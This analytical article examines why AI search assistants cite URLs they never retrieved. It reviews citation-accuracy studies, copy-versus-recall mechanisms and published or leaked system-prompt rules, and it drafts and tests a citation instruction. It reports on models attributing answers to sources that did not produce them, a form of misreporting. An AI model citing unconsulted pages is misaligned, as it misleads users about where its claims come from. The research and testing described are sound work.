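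For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the claim.

The researchers also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92% of the links still worked at every limit.

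Substitution probably explains only a small part of the unsupported claims, although a page cited from memory may well lack the detail in question. If about 5% of these models' citations were out-of-set, as on ChatGPT, that would be far too few to account for failure rates of 23% to 61%. In most cases the model presumably cited a page it had found and got its contents wrong. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) likewise found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI search engines and deep research agents.

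*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and gave them ten research tools, including a search of the medical database PubMed. Of 4,863 citations, only 0.7% pointed to nothing. A language model judged that 15.9% of the citations that did lead to a paper didn't support the claim. A judge from a different model family estimated 10.6%, and no medical experts have yet checked either figure.

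One of these errors looks a lot like a slip of memory. An agent gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of an mRNA vaccine and named the right trial, but cited the PubMed number of a study of eye disease. Unlike a web address, a PubMed number contains no words that indicate its subject. A wrong number will often lead to another real paper, which may help explain why so few of the citations failed to resolve. Jeong checked whether each paper existed and supported the claim, but not whether a tool had returned its number, so the share of these errors that came from memory is unknown.

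## Why a model writes an address from memory

A model can copy a URL from the search results or produce one from its training, either by recalling an address it saw many times or by composing one that fits a site's usual pattern. Outsiders can't inspect the commercial models that substitute URLs, so the explanation has to come from experiments on small open models and from patterns in the addresses themselves.

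### One token at a time

The Wikipedia article on Claude Shannon, the only result in Anthropic's sample search, has the address `https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Claude_Shannon`. A model could write this address without searching. The host, `en.wikipedia.org`, is one of the most common on the web, and `/wiki/` follows it in nearly every link to an article. The rest is the article's title, which is the name the user already typed, with an underscore for the space.

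A newspaper story might have an address like `https://dailycourier.example/business/refrigerant-deadline-moves-48213907`, which is invented for this example. A model that has seen many links to the newspaper can predict the host and perhaps the section. The words from the headline are harder to predict because an editor could have phrased it in many ways. The number is close to impossible to predict, since eight digits allow 100 million combinations and nothing in the story determines which one the publisher's software assigned. If the newspaper numbers its articles in order, the model can infer the first few digits from the date, but not the last ones. Unless the training text contained this exact link many times, the model can get the number right only by copying it.

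The probability that a model writes a particular address is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(URL) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token in a link depends on the question, the search results and the answer so far. Suppose that when a link begins, the model gives a probability of 95% to the start of a returned URL and 4% to the start of a Wikipedia address. Suppose also that once it starts a Wikipedia address, it completes a real article's address 90% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model copies the returned URL every time. If the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as chat products often do, the model writes a working Wikipedia link in 3.6% of cases (4% × 90%).

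If the 4% went to the newspaper instead, and the search hadn't returned the story, the model would still finish the address with eight digits. They would almost certainly be wrong, and the link would be dead.

The first few tokens therefore mostly determine whether the model copies an address or recalls one. If the search returned no Wikipedia page, for example, a model that has written `en.wikipedia.org` has no returned URL from which to copy the rest. In Markdown, the choice can come even earlier, because the link text precedes the address. A model that has written "Environment Agency" as the link text will probably write the agency's domain next, whatever the search returned.

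This explanation is inferred from how models write. If it is right, out-of-set URLs that work should mostly lead to sites whose addresses resemble page titles, and out-of-set URLs on sites that number their pages should mostly be dead. ChatGPT's out-of-set URLs fit the first prediction, since most lead to Wikipedia and most open. The second is untested because no study covered here sorted dead links by the form of their address.

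### Writing Wikipedia addresses without a search

*Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a model can find pages by writing their addresses. The researchers used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with no search tool. Each prompt contained a question, a request for Wikipedia URLs that would have the answer, and the start of a Wikipedia address for GPT-3 to complete. The researchers then fetched the pages and checked them for the correct answer.

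| Source of the page | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 76.8% | 61.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3, ten worked examples | 79.7% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| Google, limited to Wikipedia | 61.1% | 55.5% | 51.4% |

The table gives the share of questions for which the first page contained the answer. On all three sets of questions, GPT-3's remembered addresses did better than Google's top result. Given ten worked examples, GPT-3 wrote ten addresses per question, and at least one of the pages contained the answer for 84% to 90% of the questions.

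The measure can overstate success, because a long article can contain a short answer in an unrelated sentence. Some of the addresses were also invalid. The share of valid ones fell as GPT-3 wrote more of them, though it stayed above 68% for up to ten.

Ziems and colleagues think models are good at writing Wikipedia addresses from memory because the addresses contain the article titles, which a model can work out from the question. But GPT-3 did clearly worse when they asked it for titles instead of URLs. They suggest that the URL format itself prompts the model for a specific kind of information. If so, starting to write a Wikipedia address helps a model finish it.

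In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-3 models of different sizes the first 100 words of each of 10,000 well-known Wikipedia pages and asked for the pages' addresses. The larger models got far more of them right.

A current model can therefore probably recall a working address for many factual questions before it searches. GPT-3 had no returned URLs to choose from, though, so the experiment doesn't show when a model would use a remembered address instead of a returned one. The experiment also covered only Wikipedia, so it provides no evidence about numbered news addresses.

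### Copying against recall

Language models contain attention heads, which pick out earlier tokens and pass information from them to the next prediction. *Competition of Mechanisms*, a 2024 paper on how models handle false statements in a prompt, describes copying as a head attending to a token and passing it on. Researchers call the heads that do this induction heads. If the search results contain "cold" followed by "chain", and the model has just written "cold", an induction head raises the probability of "chain". Such heads can help a model copy a whole address, including its digits.

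In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that besides verbatim heads, which copy exact tokens, models have heads that copy the meaning of a word or phrase. To separate the two kinds, they disabled each in turn and asked the models to copy lists. With the verbatim heads disabled, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still copy English words. With 32 of these heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8b, with verbatim heads similarly disabled, rewrote a short piece of Python code in an equivalent but more compact form.

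Unlike a sentence, a URL can't be safely paraphrased, because the changed address leads to a different page or to none. A model can copy the words in an address either verbatim or by meaning, and copying by meaning might turn `refrigerant-deadline` into `refrigerant-phase-out-date`. An article number has no meaning, so the model can reproduce it only by copying it verbatim. Feucht and colleagues did not test URLs, and an intact model has heads for both kinds of copying, so it is unclear how often such errors happen in practice.

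Other experiments test whether a model copies an answer from its prompt or recalls one from memory. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave small models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with every wrong capital, making 62,992 combinations. The models answered from memory more often for countries that appeared more often in the training text, and when the false capital was a well-known city.

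In one model, Pythia-1.4b, the researchers found a single attention head that strongly promoted the memorised answer. When they reversed and weakened its output, the model gave the capital from the prompt in 88% of cases and the memorised one in 4%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a 2025 replication study, confirms that adjusting such heads changes how often a model repeats the false statement. It also notes that earlier studies disagree about what each component does.

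If addresses behave like capitals, a model should most readily recall the pages that its training text linked to most often, which would favour Wikipedia. Among the models Yu and colleagues tested, which had at most 2.8 billion parameters, the larger ones relied more on memory. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, however, the smaller "mini" models had the lower grounding rates. The larger commercial models may recall more addresses but cite fewer of them, because companies also train these models to use search results.

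Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied how the wording of the context affects whether a model copies from it or answers from memory. Their models copied a false answer when a sentence directly stated it as the answer to the question ("According to records, …"), but answered from memory when a sentence mentioned it without connecting it to the question ("Official logs include the … entry").

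This behaviour was partly built into the experiment, because the prompt told the models to copy an answer if the context had one and otherwise to use their own knowledge, and the researchers kept only questions on which the models could do both. How the researchers reversed the behaviour is more informative. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on irrelevant sentences and on relevant ones. Adding a multiple of that difference while the model read the prompt pushed it towards recall, and subtracting one pushed it towards copying.

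Subtracting three times the difference was enough to make the model copy from a vague sentence. Making it recall an answer despite a direct statement took 30 times the difference, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the output less fluent. The researchers therefore describe copying as easier to induce, but the push towards copying succeeded less often. On the PopQA question set, it worked in at most 34% of cases for Gemma2-2B and 46% for T5Gemma-2B, while the push towards recall reached 66% and 74%.

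For URLs, the result suggests that a model will usually copy a page's address when its excerpt plainly states the claim, and is more likely to substitute another address when the excerpt is only loosely related. That would fit the low overall rate of out-of-set citations. An auditor could check this by comparing the excerpts behind substituted citations with those behind ordinary ones.

Recall may combine several partial signals. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 study of questions such as which sport a person plays, found that some attention heads respond to the person and others to the kind of fact requested. The model adds their outputs together and gives the answer with the highest total. A model might build an address in a similar way, with the environment agency's name suggesting its domain and the topic suggesting a path such as `/refrigerants/phase-out`. It could then produce a plausible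 address for a page it never saw in training. This is an analogy, because the study did not test addresses.

### Which page looks like the right source

A model might also write a remembered address because that address is a more typical citation for the claim than the one the search returned. Training text contains a huge number of claims with sources attached, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns which sources accompany which claims. A sentence about a drug trial usually links to the journal article. A sentence about a legal deadline usually links to the law or the agency that enforces it, and rarely to a trade magazine.

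Finished text rarely shows how its author found the information. A journalist may learn of a new deadline from a trade magazine, confirm it on the agency's site and link only to the agency. A model trained on that article gets the claim and the link, but no record of the visit to the agency's site that justified the link. In the refrigerant example, the model has only the magazine's excerpt, but after a sentence about a government deadline, it may still assign the agency's address a higher probability than the magazine's.

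A model may replace the address its search returned with one from memory because the remembered page makes a better citation, or simply because that address is easier to recall. If citation quality matters, substitution should be more common when the search returns only a blog than when it returns the agency's own page. Ease of recall alone should produce little difference between the two cases.

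Amani and colleagues looked up the domains of cited URLs in the Tranco list, which ranks websites by popularity, and compared the URLs that did not come from search results with those that did.

| Service | Where the out-of-set URLs lead | Popularity of their domains |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Overwhelmingly Wikipedia | Higher than for cited search results |
| Claude | Many different sites, including salesforce.com, withorb.com and asus.com | Similar to cited search results |
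| Grok | Only x.com and droix.net | Higher than for cited search results, but there are very few URLs |

The main text of the paper describes the preference for higher-ranked domains as general, but only ChatGPT's out-of-set URLs give clear evidence of it. The appendix shows that Claude's are an exception and that Grok has too few to be strong evidence.

If ChatGPT replaced weak sources with the best authority for each claim, we would expect many links to government agencies, journals and official documentation. Its links to Wikipedia don't fit that explanation well. ChatGPT may write them because blog and forum posts often cite Wikipedia, which makes it look like a typical citation, or because Wikipedia's addresses are among the easiest to write. The ChatGPT data can't separate these two explanations.

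Claude's links may fit the citation-quality explanation better than their Tranco ranks suggest. Amani and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of authority, but Tranco ranks domains by popularity. For a question about an ASUS laptop, asus.com is the natural authority, even though Reddit is far more popular. A better test would check whether each domain belongs to the organisation the claim is about.

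The returned URLs that models cite also come from more popular domains than the search results as a whole, both in the donated conversations and when every model received the same prompts. Ease of recall is a less likely reason here, because the model could copy any returned address. Instead, the search tool may list popular sites first or give longer excerpts from them, and popular sites may answer the question more often.

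All of these comparisons are observational. They pool URLs from many conversations, so the cited URLs that the search tool did not return could differ from the ones it did return partly because they come from different kinds of questions. A hidden component that adds Wikipedia links would also produce ChatGPT's pattern.

An experiment could help test the citation-quality and ease-of-recall explanations, which could both be true. Researchers could give a model the same excerpt under two addresses, one on a personal blog and one on a government site, and count how often it cites a different address. More substitution under the blog address would support the citation-quality explanation. They could then repeat the test with claims whose obvious authoritative source uses page titles in its addresses, and with claims whose source uses page numbers. More substitution for the claims with title-based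 addresses would support the ease-of-recall explanation.

### When the answer comes before the source

The model may also write the claim from memory, as well as the address, and look for a source only afterward. Abbas and colleagues found that small models attached citations to remembered answers even when the cited passages contradicted those answers. A model that can write URLs freely may recall a source along with the claim, since the two often appeared together in the training text.

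Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define what a citation would have to do to avoid this. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software gives a model retrieved documents to answer from. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those that the model retrieved.
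2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

URL substitution breaks the first condition even when the cited page fully supports the claim. If the page was in the training text, it may have influenced the model, but the definition concerns the documents retrieved for this answer. The researchers think that a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation.

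Wallat and colleagues tested whether models choose citations after settling on an answer. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model received five Wikipedia passages with each question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited that passage for the phrase.

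A bare phrase with no context doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites what it used should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The researchers take this as a sign that post-rationalisation is common and that the model finds sources by matching words.

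These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer. The experiment also had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with such a control on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four consecutive words from the model's answer and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model repeated the answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

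Their main test used passages that the search had returned and the model had not cited.

| Questions | Citations that moved to the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control rate was zero on all four datasets. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, and because the model always picked the most likely token, it then gave its original answer and citation. The planted words therefore caused all the changes in the table. The researchers had to run the control separately for random passages, and the rate was only 0.2% across all the models they tested.

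The control mattered far more for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When any citation of the altered passage counted, the rate was 79% to 90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because the researchers had chosen these passages for being cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the effect was between 10.6 and 19.7 percentage points.

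Several differences could explain why Wallat and colleagues found 57% for relevant but uncited passages, while Khan and Bhuyan found at most 14.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models differ, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared. Their format also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original source. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, including both passages. The low rate on RAGTruth, where the sources are web pages instead of Wikipedia and the answers are longer, suggests that the rate also depends on the material.

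A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The altered passage contains the planted words of the claim, and the model had instructions to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following those instructions, and they haven't checked by hand how often that explanation applies.

The link to URL substitution is indirect. In both experiments the model chose among numbered passages it had received, so every valid citation met the first condition for faithfulness. The results show that a citation can depend on something other than where the answer came from, as it does when a model cites a page from memory. But the planted words made the model more likely to cite a passage it had received, whereas in substitution the model cites a page outside the returned set. A direct test would let the model type URLs,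 replace a fact in the returned pages as Abbas and colleagues did, and check whether answers from memory contain more out-of-set URLs than answers from the pages.

### Combining pieces of returned addresses

Rao and colleagues suggest that deep research agents may blend retrieved addresses, so an out-of-set URL need not come entirely from training. For example, an agent that received `environment-agency.example/news/leak-rules` and `coldchainweekly.example/guides/refrigerant-deadline` might cite `environment-agency.example/guides/refrigerant-deadline`, which combines the host of the first with the path of the second. This would not be URL substitution in the strict sense, because both parts were in the search results, but the address would still count as out-of-set in a log.

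Blending is an unverified hypothesis, and the high rate of apparently fabricated URLs from Gemini's deep research agent could have other causes. The agent writes far more links per answer, and the addresses GPT-3 wrote from memory became less reliable as it had to write more of them. An agent's working notes might also include the name of a source but not its URL, so the model has to reconstruct the address when it writes the report.

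An auditor who had the search results could test whether the model blended URLs it had received. The auditor would split each out-of-set URL into its host and the parts of its path, then look for each piece among the URLs the agent received. Some parts, such as `/news/`, would match by chance, so the auditor should run the same comparison against URLs from an unrelated conversation. Blending probably explains few of ChatGPT's out-of-set URLs, because most of them open, and an address assembled from two different sites rarely would.

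## What a system prompt can say about URLs

Operators can use the system prompt to say which URLs a model may cite, though they can't change what it learned in training. OpenAI and Google publish suggested wording for developers, and Anthropic and xAI publish some of the prompts behind their own assistants. Most of the wording about URLs forbids invented ones. Less of it deals with real URLs that the model learned in training, though these are the more common problem on ChatGPT.

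### Wording from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, has the most direct rule. Its block of citation rules, which developers can paste into a prompt, starts with "Only cite sources retrieved in the current workflow" and also forbids fabricated URLs. If the sources don't support a claim, the model should narrow its answer or say that it can't support the claim. Citing a Wikipedia URL from memory breaks the first rule even if the page exists. It is less clear whether "retrieved" includes a link the user pasted, or one inside a page the model opened.

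OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, which is older, has a weaker rule in its sample prompt for a research agent: "Do not invent citations." This doesn't rule out an address the model remembers correctly, because the model hasn't invented it. Another block in the guide forbids fabricated references "when you are uncertain", so it doesn't apply to an address the model is sure of. OpenAI also suggests telling the model to prefer tools over its own knowledge when it refers to specific URLs, which covers remembered links, but only as a preference.

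OpenAI's later guides have less on the subject. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to keep words like NEVER for rules without exceptions, and to give the model criteria for judgment calls such as when to search again. The suggested prompts in *Using GPT-6.2*, as of December 2026, contain no rule about URLs or citations. OpenAI wrote these prompts for behaviours it had seen in the GPT-6.2 models, so perhaps it no longer regarded invented links as a common fault. It may also have thought its separate guide to citation formatting was enough.

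In that separate guide, OpenAI tells the model never to invent a source label that the tool didn't return. But one of the guide's optional instructions, that more than half of the citations come from "widely recognized authoritative outlets", could encourage substitution. If the search returns only blogs, a model that types its own URLs can meet this quota only by citing URLs from memory. The optional block also contradicts itself, because it tells the model to ignore less reputable sites unless they are the only source, but not to ignore a relevant source because of low quality.

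Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt for "a strictly grounded assistant" that may not use its own knowledge, but the prompt doesn't mention URLs. A model could take every fact from the search results, as the prompt requires, and still link to a page from memory.

Google also recommends a two-step check for requests that depend on a live page. The model first verifies that it can access the page (the New York Times home page, in Google's example) and stops if it can't. Google warns that without this check, Gemini may produce a plausible but false response.

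### Wording from Anthropic and xAI

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. As of late November 2026, it did not publish the versions for chats with search turned on, so the published prompts can't show what Anthropic tells Claude about citing search results.

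In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text. According to its reply, the full prompt has further blocks for individual tools, including guidelines for web search and citations. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

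Willison also found that the Fable 5.1 prompt was the first Claude prompt to contain addresses outside Anthropic's own sites. They belong to three drug safety websites that Claude may recommend. Other operators could list the addresses of official pages their users often need, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training for them, but they would have to keep the list up to date.

In March 2024, Anthropic took a different approach, adding a line to Claude's prompt that began "It cannot open URLs, links, or videos" and told Claude to ask the user for the text, according to Anthropic's Alex Albert, quoted by Willison. This discourages a model from falsely claiming to have read a link, but doesn't restrict which links it writes. The line also became outdated once Claude had a tool for opening pages.

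Anthropic does not publish the prompt for Claude Code, its programming assistant, so the wording is available only from unofficial copies. Two of them, *Claude Code System Prompt* and *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* (apparently from early 2026), both contain the rule that Claude must "NEVER generate or guess URLs for the user" unless it is confident that the URLs are for helping with programming. The first copy also lets Claude use URLs from the user's messages and local files.

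The exception probably exists because programmers often want links to well-known documentation. But it only requires the model to be confident about the URL's purpose, not its correctness, so for programming questions the rule permits the remembered URLs that it otherwise forbids.

xAI publishes prompts for Grok in a public repository, but these can differ from the ones Grok actually uses. In July 2025, Willison reported that a line xAI had blamed for antisemitic answers did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. A citation rule in the repository would therefore not prove that Grok was running with it.

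### What each rule leaves open

None of this wording requires the model to open every page it cites or to label links it generates from memory. Google's access check comes close to the first requirement, and the advice in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide to label inferences comes close to the second. The table also includes a request that developers may be tempted to make when links keep failing. It comes from the prompt that mjmak posted on Google's forum in 2025.

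| Rule | Closest wording | Cited addresses it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't guess URLs | *Claude Code System Prompt* (unofficial) | Out-of-set, live or dead, except for programming | The model may not regard a well-remembered address as a guess |
| Cite only retrieved pages | OpenAI, for GPT-5.4 | Out-of-set, live or dead | Returned pages that are dead or that the model hasn't opened |
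| Open a page before citing it | Google's access check | Dead, returned or not | Live pages that don't support the claim |
| Label unverified links | OpenAI's labels for inferences | None | Out-of-set addresses remain, but the reader knows about them |
| Give a working link | mjmak's "at least one working" | Dead, returned or not, if the model can check | Live out-of-set addresses |

mjmak's prompt shows how the last rule can fail. It told Gemini to answer only with facts traceable to "the URLs you cite", to prefer primary sources, and to return NOT_FOUND if no sources existed. Gemini still made up addresses, and stronger warnings didn't help much. Nothing in the prompt required the search to have returned the URL, and a model can't tell whether an address works unless it opens the page.

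NOT_FOUND also applied to the whole answer. According to mjmak, Gemini often found the correct information and got only the links wrong. In those cases, NOT_FOUND would have been false, and the prompt gave Gemini no way to report the facts without a link.

### When the model never received the address

Some prompts include instructions to provide URLs that the model may not have. In Google's documentation for grounding with search, the answer's text and its sources are in separate fields. The sample source's URL is a redirect on Google's domain, and its title is just `aljazeera.com`.

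DEJAN's *Google's new URL context tool*, an unofficial investigation by a search marketing firm, reports that the results Gemini itself receives often contain these redirect addresses too. If so, the results may show which site an article is on but not the article's address there. When a prompt asks for the link, Gemini can copy the redirect address or try to write the publisher's address from memory, in which case it will often have to make up the path.

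This could explain why mjmak got correct answers with false links. Another developer described a similar problem in *Gemini fabricating URLs, even with search grounding*. Gemini wrote articles with search turned on and linked to non-existent reports from publishers that would have been suitable sources. The developer suspected that the prompt was too long, because grounding had worked with a short one. Neither post includes the search results, so hidden addresses are only one possible cause.

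Developers can create the same problem by asking for links in the prompt without giving the model any URLs to copy. OpenAI's citation guide lists a source's URL as optional, so a developer may supply only text and source labels.

When software attaches the links, the prompt should tell the model not to write URLs. OpenAI's search tool and xAI's Responses API add inline citations by default, but developers who use xAI's Python library have to turn them on. Doing so is probably safer than asking for links in the prompt.

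### Should a model cite pages it remembers?

The published instructions disagree about this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rule forbids remembered URLs, and the Claude Code rule allows them for programming.

The main argument for a strict rule is that it keeps citations an accurate record of what the model consulted. In the refrigerant example, the model cited an agency link it had not consulted. A strict rule is also easy to check against a log.

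The main argument for a permissive rule is that the returned page is often not the best source. A blog may repeat a figure from a government report, perhaps wrongly, and a reader who wants to check the figure needs the report. The model may well reproduce the report's address correctly from its training, especially if the page is well known, but a strict rule would let it cite only the blog.

Sometimes the user wants an address rather than evidence, as when someone asks for the tax office's website. The link is then the answer and needs to be correct. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-5.2 requires the model to browse for such requests.

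A system prompt can resolve much of the disagreement by treating links that support a claim separately from links offered as further reading. A link attached to a claim implies that the model consulted the page, so a remembered URL is misleading there even when it works. A further-reading link doesn't imply this if the model labels it as unchecked.

The best compromise is for the model to open the remembered page before citing it. If the agency's page gives 2029, the model can cite the agency. If the page still gives 2028, the user should know about the conflict. If the page doesn't open, the model can cite the magazine. This takes an extra step, and some tools don't allow it. Claude's fetch tool, for example, rejects URLs that Claude wrote from memory. In that case, the model can search for the agency's page by name. Under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide, needing to read a specific URL is a valid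 reason for another search.

Another compromise is to label the link, for example as "from memory, not checked". This works without any tool, but the model has to recognise that it is writing from memory, and the reader has to check the link. The label can also get lost when someone copies the link into another document. Auditors would have to count labelled links separately, because they lower the grounding rate as much as unlabelled ones.

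A third possibility is to name the better source without linking to it. The model could write "According to the magazine, the environment agency has moved the deadline" and link only to the magazine. The reader learns where the information originally came from, and the model doesn't give a URL from memory that could be wrong.

### Drafting an instruction

The indented lines below, in order, form an instruction for products in which the model types the URLs and can open pages. It combines a strict rule for citations with two of these compromises: opening the better source and naming it without a link.

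> Cite a page only if you received its URL in this conversation, from a search result, an opened page or the user. Copy the URL exactly. Never write a URL from memory or build one from parts.

This line is based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rule but lists where URLs may come from, because "retrieved" is ambiguous. Using NEVER fits OpenAI's later advice because the rule has no exceptions. The ban on building URLs covers addresses that combine one result's host with another's path.

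> Cite a page only for what you have read in its text or its search excerpt. If an opened page links to another page, open the second page before citing it. If you can't open it, cite the page where you found the link.

In the audited briefing, these lines would require the model to open the press release or cite the trade article that linked to it.

> If the user gives you a link, open it before you describe or cite the page. If you can't open it, say so and ask for the text.

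The request for the text comes from Anthropic's March 2024 line. Without this rule, a model might guess a page's contents from the words in its URL.

> If a more direct source probably exists, search for it. If you can't find it, cite the page you have and name the other source without a link.

This lets the operator ask for primary sources without a quota that the model might fill from memory.

> If nothing you have read supports a claim, leave it out or say that you found no source for it. An answer may contain claims without links.

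Unlike NOT_FOUND in mjmak's prompt, this applies to single claims. The model can keep the supported parts of an answer and mark the rest.

> These rules also apply when the user asks for a link. If you haven't received a suitable URL, say that you couldn't find one.

OpenAI's suggested priorities for GPT-5.4 let users override formatting preferences but not honesty rules. A model might treat a citation rule as a formatting preference, so the prompt should state which of the two it is.

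The operator should also remove conflicting requirements, such as a minimum number of links. The draft restricts URLs and citations but not reasoning, because Google warns that a broad ban such as "do not infer" can make Gemini fail at basic logic or arithmetic.

The position of the instruction may matter too. Google advises putting prohibitions at the end, because Gemini may drop them from a complex request if they come too early. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI's software places text from the `instructions` field after the conversation but leaves a developer message where the developer put it.

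Smaller models may need more detail. For GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI recommends numbered steps and an example of the correct process rather than "you MUST" alone.

### Testing it

OpenAI says clear limits on sources help reduce fabricated references, but its guide gives no figures. Its general advice is to change one thing at a time and measure the result. An operator can test an instruction that limits sources by giving the model the same questions and search results with and without it.

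The questions should cover the situations in which the instruction is supposed to help:

- The results include the primary source.
- The results include only a page that repeats it.
- No result supports an answer.
- The user supplies a link.
- An opened page links to a better source.

The tester runs the searches once, saves the results and the full pages, and replaces the live search tool with one that returns the saved material. The replacement must return the same results for a question however the model words its query. Otherwise, the instruction could change the query, and the two versions would be tested with different sources.

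Each question needs several runs, because answers vary even with identical input. Google recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature, the setting that controls this variation, at its default of 1.0, and the GPT-6.2 models don't accept a temperature setting. It would also help to test a third version of the prompt, with an unrelated instruction of the same length, to show whether any change comes from the rule or just from a longer prompt.

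The main measures are the grounding rate and the share of cited URLs that the model had received from any source. A model can improve both by citing less, so the tester also needs to count the claims without a citation, preferably without knowing which prompt produced each answer.

In this invented example, the answers contain 440 claims, and each claim has at most one citation.

| Outcome | Returned URLs cited | Out-of-set URLs cited | Claims without a citation | Grounding rate |
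|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 380 | 20 | 40 | 95.0% |
| Instruction, good result | 396 | 4 | 40 | 99.0% |
| Instruction, overcautious result | 366 | 4 | 70 | 98.9% |

The grounding rate is almost the same in the last two rows, but in the good result the model replaced 16 out-of-set URLs with returned ones, while in the overcautious result it dropped those 16 and also cited 14 fewer returned pages. The tester should check whether any of the saved results support the uncited claims. If a saved result supports a claim, the model missed a citation; otherwise it was right to leave the claim uncited. The tester should also count claims that disappeared from the answers, because the instruction permits the model to omit them.

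The test has to be fairly large because out-of-set URLs are uncommon. Each version of the prompt needs about 900 citations for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their rate from 5% to 2.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 225 answers at ChatGPT's average of four citations per answer. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 citations per version. The real numbers are higher because these figures assume that citations are independent, but citations in one answer tend to resemble each other, as do repeated runs of one question.

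Saved results can't show how the instruction affects searching. A citation rule might change how often a model searches, just as giving o4-mini another model's instructions changed how often it searched. An operator can check this with a smaller test on live search, counting searches as well as citations.

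## Why instructions do not eliminate it

A model given the rule "Never write a URL from memory" can still do so. The rule is part of the model's input, along with the question and the search results. It makes remembered URLs less likely, but not impossible.

### How a rule changes the odds

A model calculates a score for each token it might write next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

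P(token i) = e^(score i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Since e raised to any finite power is above zero, no token's probability is ever exactly zero. Suppose that when a link begins, the model will start either a returned URL or a remembered one. The odds of substitution depend only on the difference between the two scores:

odds = P(remembered) ÷ P(returned) = e^(score of remembered − score of returned)

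A rule that lowers this difference by a fixed amount therefore divides the odds by a fixed factor. In this invented example, the rule lowers the difference by 2.35, which divides the odds by 10.5. Real instructions won't affect every citation equally, but the example shows how one rule can nearly eliminate some substitutions while leaving others common.

| Chance of substitution without the rule | Odds without it | Odds with it | Chance with the rule |
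|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.024 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.095 | 8.7% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.8 | 64% |

The 5% case might be an ordinary claim from a news article that the search returned. The 80% case might be a sentence about a famous law, where the official text is the obvious source, the model can produce its URL from training, and the search returned only a blog.

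Even the low rates add up over a long report. If a report has 40 independent citations and each has a 5% chance of substitution, the chance of at least one substitution is 87%. The rule cuts each citation's chance to 0.5%, but the report's chance is still 18%. If two of the 40 citations would have an 80% chance without the rule, the report's chance with the rule is 57%, and those two account for about three quarters of the expected substitutions.

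Citations aren't independent, so substitutions will probably cluster, leaving more reports with none and more with several than the calculation predicts. The calculation also assumes that the rate per citation doesn't rise with the number of citations. *GhostCite* (2026) gives this assumption some support. It asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found no consistent link between the number requested and the share that were made up, although it tested bibliographic references, not URLs.

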